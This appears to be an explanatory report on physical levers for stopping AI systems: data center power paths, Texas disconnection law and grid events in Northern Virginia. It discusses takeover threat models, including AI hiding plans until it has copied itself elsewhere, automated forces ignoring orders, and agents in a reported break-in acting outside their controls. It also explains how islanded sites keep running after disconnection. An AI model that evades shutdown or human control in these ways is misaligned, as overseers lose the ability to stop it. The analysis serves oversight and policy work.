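# Physical means of stopping AI systems, and what automation does to them

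## What a physical lever is and why automation might remove it

An AI system is software, but it runs on physical things: chips, electricity, the cables that link the chips to other computers, and the people who bring fuel and replace broken parts. Taking away any one of these will eventually stop the software, which is why people often answer fears about AI with "just unplug it". The idea is about as old as the computer. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing considered keeping thinking machines subservient by switching off their power at chosen moments. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that we "always have something to stop them". *Un-unpluggability*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, says that officials at the British foreign ministry asked about unplugging AI when the essay's author visited to discuss the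 technology.

Pulling the plug stops a desktop computer, but it may not stop the AI systems that worry people. The strongest AI systems run across many machines, so a company can turn off individual servers without stopping the whole system. The machines may also be out of reach. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, points out in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* that AI can run on computers outside US jurisdiction.

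It also assumes that somebody notices in time and is willing to act. The If Anyone Builds It web page *Can we just pull the plug?*, which accompanies a book on superhuman AI, disputes both assumptions. It argues that a smart enough AI would hide its plans until it had copies elsewhere, and that companies are slow to switch off what earns them money. The first claim is a prediction about systems smarter than people, while the second describes how companies have behaved so far, which may be changing. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that take actions on their own, such as running code or sending messages) broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then told its responders to pause suspicious activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, Scribner reports.

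### The lever and the four questions

A physical lever is a way of stopping or constraining an AI system by acting on its power, hardware, connections, fuel, upkeep or machines rather than its software. Examples include opening a circuit breaker, pulling out a network cable, declining to deliver diesel, leaving a failed cooling pump unrepaired, and pressing a robot's emergency stop button.

Much of what is called an "AI kill switch" is not a physical lever. The software company MuleSoft, for example, sells a product that blocks the credentials an agent needs to do its work. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require developers of the most advanced models to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*). Developers could presumably meet much of this requirement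 with software.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, arranges the possible responses in six steps. The developer monitors the system, then revokes its credentials or takes it off the network, then shuts down the model. If that fails, the data center's operator shuts down the facility, then network companies are compelled to cut the facility's connections, and finally the utility or grid operator disconnects it from the grid. The later steps rely mostly on physical levers. Grid disconnection is last because it is the least precise and most costly.

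A physical lever matters most when a moderately dangerous system runs on hardware that people can identify and its developer cannot stop it. In milder cases nobody needs the lever, and in worse ones it may not work, because an agent that can set itself up on other machines faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order will survive the loss of any one building. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) similarly distinguishes incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible.

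Four questions decide what a given lever is worth.

1. Who can reach it? Somebody has to stand next to it or hold a working link to it.
2. Who may use it? Ownership, contracts and law settle this, sometimes badly. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT gets to press the button when AI sits inside business software.
3. Does it stop the AI? Spare power, copies elsewhere and concealment can all defeat a lever that works perfectly as a piece of equipment.
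4. Can society bear the cost? The more people rely on a system, the more of them have a reason to oppose switching it off, a difficulty that *Un-unpluggability* raises by asking who the "we" in "can we just unplug it" is.

A bad answer to any one of them is enough to spoil the lever.

For example, a mid-sized company might have one server room in its basement, where a server runs an AI model. An agent built on that model checks invoices and sends payment instructions to the bank. One morning, the agent starts paying suppliers that do not exist. The physical lever is the breaker panel on the wall, which two technicians with keys to the room can reach. Company rules let either of them use it, though if the company rented the room, its contract with the landlord would matter too.

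The breaker may not stop the AI. Batteries under the rack keep the server running for another ten minutes unless the technician switches those off too. Even with the batteries off, a payment instruction that the AI has already sent may still go through, as Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* points out about a similar case. And if the company had rented its model from a cloud provider, cutting power to the basement would leave the model running in the provider's building.

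Tripping the breaker here does little harm, because real suppliers only wait a day for their money. If a hospital's patient records were on the same circuit, tripping it would do far more. Large firms are closer to the hospital. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, written by an executive of a data-software vendor, argues that firms run thousands of models and services on shared infrastructure, and that shutting it all down to stop one agent does more damage than the incident.

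### How power reaches a chip

The basement server draws perhaps ten kilowatts. Power for AI data centers is measured in megawatts (thousands of kilowatts) and gigawatts (thousands of megawatts). A leading AI chip draws roughly one to two kilowatts, about as much as a hair dryer. After allowing for cooling, a 100-megawatt site can therefore run tens of thousands of chips, and a gigawatt site hundreds of thousands. OpenAI has announced plans for more than 30 gigawatts in total, more than the highest electricity demand ever recorded in New England, according to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

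A site gets its power from the grid or from behind-the-meter generation, meaning a plant at the site, on the customer's side of the utility meter. Grid power arrives through a high-voltage line and a substation, whose transformers lower the voltage. The power then passes through breakers, heavy switches that can interrupt a large current on command or automatically when a fault occurs. It next reaches the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the batteries or similar storage that keep a data center running during an outage until other power arrives, often from diesel generators. Distribution equipment splits the supply among the racks, the tall frames that hold the servers. Power supplies in the rack convert alternating current to direct current, and small regulators beside each chip lower the voltage to about one volt.

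A person can interrupt this path at any stage, but the effect depends on where. Cutting power at the rack stops that rack at once. Opening a breaker between the UPS and the racks stops a whole hall. Opening the utility's breaker outside the fence may stop nothing for hours or days, because the batteries and generators are there to keep the site running when the grid connection is lost. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup kept data centers running after they had lost the grid. The utility and whoever can give it orders therefore control the breaker with the weakest immediate effect, while the company's own staff control the stronger ones indoors.

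### Automating a task and moving its control

People often use "automation" for two changes that affect levers differently. Consider a pump that an attendant starts and stops by hand. The owner could automate the task by fitting a controller that starts the pump whenever the tank runs low. Nobody would decide each start, but an attendant who is still on site could stop the pump by hand. The owner could instead have the attendant run the pump from a screen in a city 500 kilometers away. A person would still decide each start and could still refuse, but nobody would be near the switch, and the refusal would take effect only if the network and the software worked.

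Once a pump is automated, nobody has to decide when it runs, and if its controls are also moved elsewhere, nobody has to be near it. Owners often make both changes, because a machine that doesn't need constant attention is also easy to supervise remotely, and one remote supervisor can replace many attendants. An owner who keeps a hand switch on the pump and someone within an hour's drive still has a physical lever, though a slow one.

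### The argument from lost refusals

An AI takeover here means that AI systems gain control over society which people cannot take back. An AI that attempted one today would depend on its opponents to run power stations, repair transformers, drive trucks and install chips, and any of them could refuse. It could try to deceive, pay or threaten them, but it would have to keep doing so for years. If machines already did these jobs, the AI would only need to control the machines, so it could get further without being any smarter. The extreme case is what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, which, together with its supporting industry, could survive and multiply even if every human died.

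Automating a job removes one possible refusal, but the jobs do not count equally. Suppose that ten trades are each indispensable to a data center, and that each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing to serve a dangerous system. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. It falls to 41 percent when five of the trades are automated, 10 percent when nine are, and zero when all ten are. The figures are invented, but in any such case each further trade automated lowers the chance by more than the one before. A single indispensable trade that people still do can matter a great deal, provided that its members know what they are serving and that their refusal takes effect in time. An electrician's refusal can take effect within seconds, while a fuel driver's takes effect only when the tanks run dry.

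This arithmetic is weakest in its assumption of independence. Dung and Mai, who study layered protections against AI failures, stress that such layers help only to the extent that they do not fail together. A capable system could make refusals fail together by feeding everyone the same false readings, so that no trade sees a reason to refuse. Colgan and colleagues treat several simultaneous failures as something an adversarial system would try to cause, rather than as bad luck.

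*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of the argument that does not depend on a scheming AI. It argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also need human labor and thought, so whoever is in charge has to keep enough people willing to work. For example, even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. A government cannot antagonize its police and soldiers too far, and an individual officer can refuse an order. Replacing them with machines weakens both limits. Unions also lose leverage when employers can use AI instead of workers. Competition pushes firms and states in this direction because those that insist on human involvement fall behind, so this can happen without anyone intending it.

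Some of their evidence comes from rentier states, countries that live on income such as oil revenue more than on taxes, and whose governments are less answerable to citizens as a result. The comparison is suggestive, but these states still need human soldiers and clerks, so it covers only a partial loss of dependence on people. The rest of the case is reasoning about incentives, which applies fairly directly to physical levers because the drivers, line workers and guards whose cooperation an institution needs are often the people who could stop a machine. The worry also extends to human owners, since one who wants to keep a dangerous system running benefits as much as the system does when workers can no longer refuse.

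In the second part of his essay *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a mechanism that could make many refusals disappear at once. Training keeps whatever behavior scores well, and a system that sought influence for its own sake would score well because good performance would gain it influence. Christiano does not claim to know how often training would produce such systems. Any that it did produce would act usefully as long as society could recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together. Once society could no longer recover, their incentives would change.

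He expects the break to come during a crisis, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock causes a few automated systems to fail. Those failures make the world less like the one other systems were trained in, so more systems fail, and frightened people make the situation worse. In a bloodless version, military leaders issue an order, find that the automated forces ignore it, and discover that their emergency response has the same problem.

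Christiano himself says that any precise vision of catastrophe is very unlikely to come true. The cascade is the better-supported part of his scenario, because it could begin without any system seeking influence, and power grids already suffer failures that spread from one component to the next. It is still conjecture that AI systems would wait to act until people could not recover. Agents in the Hugging Face break-in did work together outside their intended controls, but this happened during one company's tests, and no essential service depended on them.

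### What automation adds, and dependence without control

One could object that this argument also applies to ordinary machines, which people have long depended on. During Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), a listener asked whether a large fraction of humanity would die if the power grid went down now, and Christiano thought it plausible. Another listener brought up PID controllers, the simple feedback devices that hold temperatures and speeds steady throughout industry, and whose simultaneous failure would also be a disaster.

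People depend on PID controllers, but the controllers do not rule the world. They have no plans, they do not coordinate, and a technician can replace one without opposition. Dependence makes a shutdown disruptive, but machines have control only if they act together against people's orders and people cannot take the work back in time. Christiano judged in 2023 that if every system built with deep learning, the method behind current AI, had turned on people at that moment, people would probably have been all right. That judgment will soon be out of date as companies hand over more work. He also expects that even in good futures AI systems will at some point be able to take over collectively, but that people will let them reach that point only once confident that the systems would not try.

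Automation can also add levers. A utility that once had to send a crew to open a switch can now open it from a control room. One supervisor can stop fifty automated machines, whereas stopping fifty manually driven ones required every driver to agree. Human refusal was never very dependable, because people obey bad orders and believe false reports, while a plain mechanical switch cannot be persuaded. The growth of AI has also concentrated much of its hardware in a few enormous sites that nobody could hide. Jesse Jenkins, who models energy systems at Princeton, calls data centers "the largest single points of consumption of electricity in history" in the article that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

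These gains are smaller than they look. Colgan and colleagues note that running a finished model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could host a runaway system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have produced it. A remote switch can also be attacked. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article against the AI Kill Switch Act, treats a built-in switch as a danger in itself. The concern is fair for any stop command sent over a network, because an intruder might send or block it. A hand-operated breaker inside a locked room has neither problem, but somebody has to be there to use it.

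Installing a new switch also doesn't give anyone the legal authority to use it. Colgan and colleagues find that if the United States decided tomorrow that it had to stop an AI system by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and legally.

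## Texas Senate Bill 6: the legal power to disconnect a data center

Texas Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, requires new data centers and other very large customers to be ready to disconnect from the grid when electricity runs short. Legislators were concerned about blackouts and electricity bills rather than dangerous software, but the law settles several questions that officials would otherwise have to work out during an AI emergency, such as who gives the order, who carries it out and what equipment must already be in place.

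The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state. During a winter storm in February 2021, it had utilities cut power to millions of people to save the rest of the grid. Many data centers are now asking to connect. *Texas Senate Bill 6* (Van Winkle, 2025), a presentation from the Public Utility Commission of Texas, which oversees ERCOT, lists 189 gigawatts of requests from large customers. By June 2026 the total was 438 gigawatts, almost 90 percent of it for data centers, according to *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026). That is several times the most power the grid has ever supplied at once. Much of that capacity will probably never be built, since some developers request connections in several places for a single project.

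### Which customers the law covers

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) sets one threshold by size and another by voltage. A customer that requests a new or bigger connection counts as a large load, and must meet special standards, if its site would then draw more than 75 megawatts. The commission can lower that figure but not raise it. Utilities must also be able to curtail, meaning reduce or cut off, power to customers that connect to the high-voltage transmission network after December 31, 2025. The act sets no minimum size for this duty, though a 75-megawatt data center would normally connect at that voltage.

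Before the customer connects, the utility must set a procedure for curtailing its power and install any equipment this requires. This timing favors the authorities, because a developer waiting for power has a strong reason to accept a switch, while the owner of a running data center could dispute one for years. City-owned utilities and electric cooperatives have the same duty, so a developer cannot avoid it by choosing a different supplier. The duty does not cover data centers that connected before 2026.

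The act also exempts two kinds of customer from the curtailment duty: natural gas facilities that the state has designated as critical, because power plants need their gas, and industrial customers for whom an interruption would endanger people on the premises. It would be hard for an ordinary data center to qualify under either exemption.

### Who gives the order and who opens the breaker

The act describes two ways to take a large data center off the grid in an emergency, starting with the milder one. When reserves run low, ERCOT can give notice to large customers whose backup generators can carry at least half of their site's demand. It then uses up the services it can buy on the market, except those that steady the grid's frequency. If that is not enough, ERCOT can direct the utility to make these customers either run their generators or cut their demand.

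The harsher method is firm load shed, the ordered disconnection of customers when supply cannot meet demand, as happened in Texas in 2021. ERCOT tells the utilities to cut demand, and the utilities open breakers. The curtailment equipment is for this stage. Under the act, the utility should confer with the customer first where feasible, but it does not need the customer's consent.

A separate program pays large electricity users to cut back before an expected emergency. It requires at least 24 hours' notice, and customers join by choice, so it would be of little use against a site whose owner or software resisted shutdown.

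Under both emergency powers, the utility carries out ERCOT's instructions. Utility Dive describes the act as giving the grid operator authority to disconnect data centers, which is true in effect, but an ERCOT operator would still depend on somebody at the utility to do it. That person may be able to do it remotely. A draft of ERCOT's planning guide required breakers that the transmission operator could open remotely. In *PGRR Comments* (2024), a group of steel mills called opening them without warning "extremely dangerous" and asked for at least 30 minutes' notice.

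The mills' concern is reasonable because their workers are around molten metal. A data center is safer to switch off suddenly. Half an hour's notice gives mill workers time to get clear, but at a data center hosting a runaway AI, it might give the system time to copy itself elsewhere. Rules that treat notice as a courtesy to the customer would need an exception for that case.

### How a site can obey and keep computing

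Suppose a 200-megawatt AI data center connected in 2026 and has enough generators to run everything on site. On a hot evening, reserves fall and ERCOT has the utility order the site to run its backup generators or curtail its load. The site starts its generators and stops drawing from the grid. This frees 200 megawatts for the grid, which is all ERCOT wanted, and the site has complied with the law while keeping every chip running.

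Suppose the emergency worsens and the utility opens the site's breaker during firm load shed. The site's backup takes over, and again nothing stops. The site is islanding, which means running on its own generation while disconnected from the grid. A neighboring data center with no generators would lose power once its batteries ran down, so whether the order stops an AI depends on the backup equipment the data center's owner bought.

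The act puts one indirect limit on this. Under the act, an order to run backup generators does not authorize anyone to break emissions rules, and air permits often cap the hours such generators may run. A site that had used up its hours would have to cut its power use. However, grid emergencies usually last hours rather than weeks, so sites would seldom reach the cap, and an owner determined to keep an AI running might choose to pay the fine.

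To shut the computers off, officials would need an order that covered the site's own generators as well as its grid connection. Senate Bill 6 does not provide for such an order. It does require large loads to tell their utility about backup generation that can carry at least half of the site, and the utility must pass this information on to ERCOT. Officials could therefore find out beforehand which sites covered by these standards would probably stop if disconnected.

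### The rules as they stand in October 2026

The act left much of the detail to the commission, whose main rule on connecting large loads, section 25.194 of the state's administrative code, was a draft in March 2026. According to Boldt (2026), in *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*, the draft covered new sites of 75 megawatts or more, sites that grew past that size, and large sites that added another 75 megawatts. It set a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a gigawatt site. According to Blumrosen (2026), in *Public Utility Commission Of Texas Issues Proposed Rules For Large Load Interconnections*, it also required customers to pay the full direct cost of their own connection.

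The commission adopted a weaker form of the rule on September 18. It dropped the non-refundable fee and extended developers' deadlines for switching on (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). These changes don't affect the curtailment powers, which come from the act.

A second rule, section 25.205, covers net metering, in which a data center sits beside a power plant and takes power from it directly. The act requires the commission to review any such arrangement between a new large load and a plant that was already serving the grid on its own in September 2025. ERCOT has 120 days to study the proposal. The commission then has 60 days to approve it, reject it or attach conditions, and if it misses that deadline, the proposal counts as approved. The conditions can require the data center to reduce its load during certain events. The review does not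 cover a new plant built for a data center.

On July 23, 2026, the commission ruled on a 260-megawatt AI data center beside a wind farm of about the same capacity, one of the first big tests of the law. Utility Dive reports that the data center must be able to shed its full load within 30 minutes during a grid emergency, by physical breaker if necessary. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice when practicable, and the operator may volunteer to respond within 10 minutes. The site cannot collect payments for cutting its power use under programs tied to the arrangement.

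The developer, Crusoe, and the site's future operator, Ensign, had called this disproportionate. Another data center already planned for the same wind farm was subject to a curtailment condition. Together the two would draw about 525 megawatts, twice what the wind farm can produce. Switching off the earlier one would presumably return the wind farm's whole output to the grid, so the companies saw no need to switch off theirs. The commission disagreed, because a second data center that stayed on would still use power the grid needed in an emergency.

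This order looks close to ideal as a physical means of stopping AI, because it requires a full shutdown of the load within minutes, with a breaker as the last resort. But stricter disconnection rules will probably also lead companies to build more data centers that can run without the grid. Chris Talley, co-founder of the firm GridTracker, wrote on LinkedIn after the decision that such a design "now essentially requires full backup capacity". He later told Utility Dive that he meant enough to run the site off-grid for a meaningful time. He called this an untested assumption and named a pending application by Amazon and the power company Vistra as the case to watch.

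Texas has also tried to make curtailment part of the terms for connecting to the grid. In June 2026 the commission approved a process called Batch Zero, which studies many requests together. According to Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026), each site in the study gets a firm amount of power that it has no duty to cut back. To go above that amount, it must either pair with on-site generation or agree to follow ERCOT's instructions at all times. A site that wants 300 megawatts and gets 100 firm could have the other 200 if it lets ERCOT reduce them on any day, emergency or not. This gives ERCOT routine practice in controlling how much power a data center draws from the grid, but again no control over what happens behind the meter.

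The newest power to disconnect data centers addresses how they respond to voltage dips. When voltage drops for a fraction of a second, many switch to their own power at once, which can destabilize the grid. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) contains a rule, in force since August 1, that requires newer sites to stay connected through such dips. If a site fails and its operation poses an imminent risk to reliability, ERCOT may require it to disconnect until the customer shows that it can comply. This order can last indefinitely, unlike emergency orders, which end when supply recovers.

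Large customers fought the rule. A group of industrial users argued that ERCOT has no authority to impose standards on retail customers and wanted "guidance" instead of "requirements". A blockchain industry council also questioned ERCOT's authority. The commission approved the rule anyway. *Texas PUC approves 'ride-through' rules for data centers* (DiGangi, 2026) quotes a member of the commission's staff, who wrote that the danger grows with each large computational load that connects. Companies that contest a rule with such a plain technical basis would surely contest a disconnection based on somebody's judgment of their software.

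### Disconnecting a site because of what its AI is doing

Neither Senate Bill 6 nor the rules around it let anyone disconnect a data center because of what an AI is doing there. The powers they grant all depend on an electrical problem, such as a shortage of supply or a site that drops off the grid when it shouldn't. If an AI were breaking into banks from a Texas data center while the grid was working normally, ERCOT would have no grounds to act.

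ERCOT might even have to refuse, because the commission's older rule on emergencies, *§25.200. Load Shedding, Curtailments, and Redispatch*, requires it to direct "non-discriminatory" load shedding. Texas does allow some customers to be curtailed first for electrical reasons. Van Winkle noted that ERCOT planned to recommend curtailing data centers in new net-metering arrangements ahead of other firm customers. But nothing in these rules supports singling out one data center for the conduct of its software. A governor could try to use disaster powers, and a prosecutor could ask a court for an injunction against the owner, but both would be making an untested legal argument while the AI was running.

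Federal emergency law is mostly meant to keep power flowing. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy respond to an electricity emergency by ordering temporary connections and the generation, delivery or transmission of power. Its list of emergencies ends with "other causes", so a lawyer could try to argue that it covers other kinds of emergency, but the remedies it names are ways to get electricity to people who lack it.

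Section 215A of the same act is a better fit. It covers grid security emergencies, including cyberattacks that threaten critical parts of the grid. Once the President declares one in writing, the Secretary can order the owners, operators and users of that infrastructure to take emergency measures for up to 15 days at a time. An AI's attack on the grid might well qualify as such an emergency, but an attack on hospitals or banks probably would not, however much harm it did. This is consistent with the finding by Colgan and colleagues that no official could cut an AI system's power both quickly and legally.

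Other US regions have less legal power to disconnect data centers than Texas does. PJM, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and East Coast, wanted large new customers to secure extra power or risk being cut off first in an emergency. In the fall of 2026, federal regulators rejected that part of its plan and held that states decide whom to cut off, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. PJM can still keep a registry of large loads, which starts on October 12. David Rosner, a federal commissioner, said that data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, and urged state regulators to write rules requiring this. Texas could move sooner because its grid has few links to other states and lies mostly outside federal rate regulation.

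Québec comes closer to regulating what computers do. Hydro-Québec, the province's public power company, has a separate rate for businesses that devote at least 50 kilowatts of capacity to cryptocurrency mining. These customers must cut their demand to 5 percent of its recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. A customer that asks for power for another purpose can face different connection costs if Hydro-Québec finds it mining within five years.

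A power company can therefore treat two identical buildings differently because of the computation inside them. But Québec did this to manage its electricity supply, and cryptocurrency mining is unusually easy to define. A dangerous AI agent would run on the same kind of chips as an AI that answers customer emails, and may well run in the same data center, so nobody could distinguish the two by reading the electricity meter.

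### Refusing power before a site opens

So far, the most forceful way Texas has used electricity against data centers has been to stop new ones from connecting. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a "comprehensive verification and audit" of every data center in ERCOT's connection process (quoted in Furman, Zavodnick and Brum, 2026, *How Power Grid Delays Are Reshaping Data Center Deals*). The order put Batch Zero on hold. By then the queue had reached 474 gigawatts, DiGangi reports.

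Some developers could have gotten around this by building islanded sites, which never connect to the grid. On September 21, Abbott blocked that option too by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data center projects until the audit is finished. According to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance* (2026), the pause covers sites that planned to make all their own power, and even separate companies building power plants to serve them. A generator needs an air permit whether or not it connects to the grid. Among the Texas measures, this is the one that directly affects a data center's private power supply, and it works through air and water permits rather than electricity law.

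Abbott's reasons were grid reliability and security, household bills, and water (National Law Review, *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting*, 2026). ERCOT expects to finish the audit in mid-December, but the September order has no fixed end date. It is unclear whether the agency may keep processing applications during the halt so that it could issue permits quickly afterward.

The pause avoids some of the problems of emergency disconnection. One official could order it at once, it needs no switch, and nobody loses a service they already use, although developers and their suppliers lose time and money. But it would not stop an AI system that is already running, because it does not affect operating data centers. It can only slow the growth of computing power in one state, and a company in a hurry can build in another.

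### Using grid access for AI safety

In 2026, a writer on an online forum that AI safety researchers use proposed that grid rules take AI into account. The writer reasons that people can copy a model or smuggle chips, but a site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs land, transformers and permits, and is hard to move or hide. The proposal would use the site's dependence on these things at several points in its life.

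A developer asking for a very large connection would first disclose whether the site will train or run the most advanced AI models, who its main customers are, who can access its computers from abroad, and whether its backup power could keep it running after a disconnection. Outside auditors would then check these answers and confirm that the shutdown equipment works. Utilities already rely on outside judgment in this way when they wait for an electrical or fire inspector to approve a building before connecting it.

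Access would then depend on the results. A site that passed might get its connection sooner or have a stronger claim to uninterrupted power, while one that refused to answer might wait. Governments already attach other conditions to data centers. Singapore awards new capacity through a competitive application, and Ireland expects new data centers to provide generation. Finally, the law would allow officials to cut power to a particular site once a competent authority certified that the site was plausibly and materially enabling an ongoing threat. Time limits, logs and a later review would guard against misuse.

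Grid operators have no expertise in AI, so a rule requiring ERCOT to judge whether a model is dangerous would be a bad one. The author agrees and proposes that a body that understands AI or cybersecurity make the judgment and the grid operator only carry it out. This is reasonable, but somebody would have to create that body, give it access to the sites and let it decide within minutes on incomplete evidence. Even if that body certified a model as dangerous, ERCOT would have no way under Senate Bill 6 to act on the certificate.

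The author also concedes that energy measures are weak against AI that is cheap to run, spread over many places, abroad or hidden, and that lobbying could raise the thresholds and multiply the exemptions until the rules had no effect. Cutting off a site might take down a hospital's records along with the dangerous system, or destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Companies could also avoid grid rules by generating their own power, so the author suggests that large private power plants might need a safety review too. The author ends by recommending further study rather than any particular law.

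Disclosure looks like the most workable part. Texas already makes large customers report their backup generators and say whether they have requested similar connections elsewhere in the state, so a few more questions would add little work. But the answers might not reveal much. Van Winkle notes that regulators sometimes deal with a data center's owner and sometimes with its tenant, and an owner may know little about what its tenants' models are doing.

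Emergency curtailment would matter most in a crisis, but it has the same gap as Senate Bill 6 unless the order also covers on-site generators. It is also the part most open to abuse. The author worries that governments could use energy rules for censorship or to favor particular companies. Abbott's pause was about utility bills and water, but it shows that one official can hold up much of an industry with a letter, and a governor hostile to an AI company could write a similar one.

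## Northern Virginia, July 2024: what happens when data centers leave the grid at once

Cutting off many data centers at once would also disturb the grid that serves everyone else. On July 10, 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data center load in Northern Virginia disconnected from the grid without anyone ordering it. The grid withstood the loss, but engineers have worried since then about larger ones, and an emergency shutdown of AI could cause one deliberately.

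### Six dips in 82 seconds

At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrester, which protects a power line from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. *Incident Review*, a report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, describes what followed. Breakers cleared the fault within 42 milliseconds. They then closed again automatically, as they usually do, because many faults disappear once the current stops. This fault was permanent, so each attempt to reconnect the line caused another short circuit. With three attempts at each end of the line, the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lowered the voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal, and none lasted longer than 66 milliseconds.

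A data center's uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over during such a dip. If it runs on batteries, it normally returns the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But data center owners told NERC that many sites also count the dips. Typically, after three within a minute, the site switches to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours. Some sites use a flywheel coupled to a diesel engine instead, and these usually have to be transferred back by hand even after a single dip.

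The sites reacted alike because their owners had adopted similar settings. Staying on backup power after repeated voltage dips is a sensible precaution for one building, but when dozens of customers across a whole district do it at once, the effect on the grid is like losing one very large customer.

*Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation (Bauer, 2025), lists about 60 "individual data center load points" at 25 to 30 substations, each of which lost between 2 and 85 megawatts. Accounts of the event often mention 60 data centers, but one data center can have several load points, so the number of sites may have been lower.

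After the data centers disconnected, the grid's frequency rose from 60 hertz to 60.047 and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 107 percent of normal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage. Neither figure was dangerous, and the load's return caused no serious trouble. NERC warned, however, that large loads reconnecting too quickly could cause problems, and it advised utilities to agree on reconnection rates with their large customers.

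The customers' own controls, not utility equipment, disconnected this load, and the customers' staff decided when to reconnect it. The computers kept running on batteries and generators. POWER Magazine, a trade publication, points out that an event like this doesn't appear as a problem in a data center's own log.

### Why losing demand disturbs a grid

A grid stores very little electricity, so generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. Most large generators spin in step with the grid's frequency. When a power station fails, the others make up the shortfall with energy from their own rotation and slow down, as ERCOT's *Inertia* (2018) explains. When demand disappears, steam and water still push the turbines as hard as before, so the surplus energy speeds them up and frequency rises. Voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines.

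Grid operators have long planned for the sudden loss of a big power station, but not for customers disconnecting just as suddenly. When that happens, generators can cut their output, unless they are already running at their minimum.

The first rate of change of frequency is

df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2E)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the power suddenly lost, and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines. The 2 is there because the energy of a spinning mass grows with the square of its speed, so a 2 percent rise in energy produces only about a 1 percent rise in speed.

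Suppose a 60-hertz grid stores 300 gigawatt-seconds, an illustrative figure, and loses 1.5 gigawatts of demand. Frequency starts to rise at 60 × 1.5 / (2 × 300), or 0.15 hertz per second. A loss of 5 gigawatts raises the rate to 0.5. ERCOT (2026) has published two modeled cases for Texas, with about 201 gigawatt-seconds in the base case and 174 when fewer machines are spinning. The table applies the formula to all three stored-energy values. It includes a loss of 3.2 gigawatts because ERCOT treats that as the most demand Texas can safely lose at once.

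| Demand lost | 300 GW-s (illustrative) | 201 GW-s (Texas base case) | 174 GW-s (Texas low case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 GW | 0.15 Hz/s | 0.22 Hz/s | 0.26 Hz/s |
| 3.2 GW | 0.32 Hz/s | 0.48 Hz/s | 0.55 Hz/s |
| 5 GW | 0.50 Hz/s | 0.75 Hz/s | 0.86 Hz/s |

The formula applies only to roughly the first half-second, which Texas RE, the regional reliability body, attributes to stored energy. After that, generators and batteries begin to respond. Even so, half a second at 0.5 hertz per second adds 0.25 hertz, about five times the peak rise in July 2024. The Virginia event moved frequency so little partly because the state belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, which has far more spinning machinery than the Texas grid. In Texas, a single industrial customer that repeatedly dropped off between 2020 and 2023 pushed frequency as high as 60.11 hertz, and recovery took seven minutes (ERCOT, 2024).

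### The larger event of July 2026

A second loss of about 1,500 megawatts hit the same utility's territory in February 2025. At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service, and PJM, the region's grid operator, had its largest event of this kind.

The data centers left the grid in two waves. First, 2,970 megawatts of data centers moved to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to leave. The two waves add up to 4,069 megawatts, but PJM's total load fell by only 3,779, and PJM gives the loss as approximately 3,800. Load that returned between the waves might explain the difference. Henry's *Large Load Risk*, written for Texas RE, puts the loss at roughly 3,000 megawatts, which is close to the first wave alone.

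PJM's operators turned down generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes; the standard allows 30. The second wave of disconnections is more worrying than the total load lost, because those sites were reacting to the first group's departure. An official who cut off 3 gigawatts at once could unintentionally lose another gigawatt.

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said data centers are "too sensitive to the kind of voltage that they like". He compared them to wind and solar plants, whose electronics also used to disconnect during minor disturbances until the industry changed the settings.

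### How much Texas can lose at once

*NOGRR Comments* (Bigbee, 2026) reports that ERCOT's studies find a risk of cascading outages, where one failure sets off the next, if more than 3,200 megawatts of such load in one area could trip together. In September 2025, ERCOT (2025) still assumed a threshold of 2,600 megawatts, so the threshold depends a good deal on the study.

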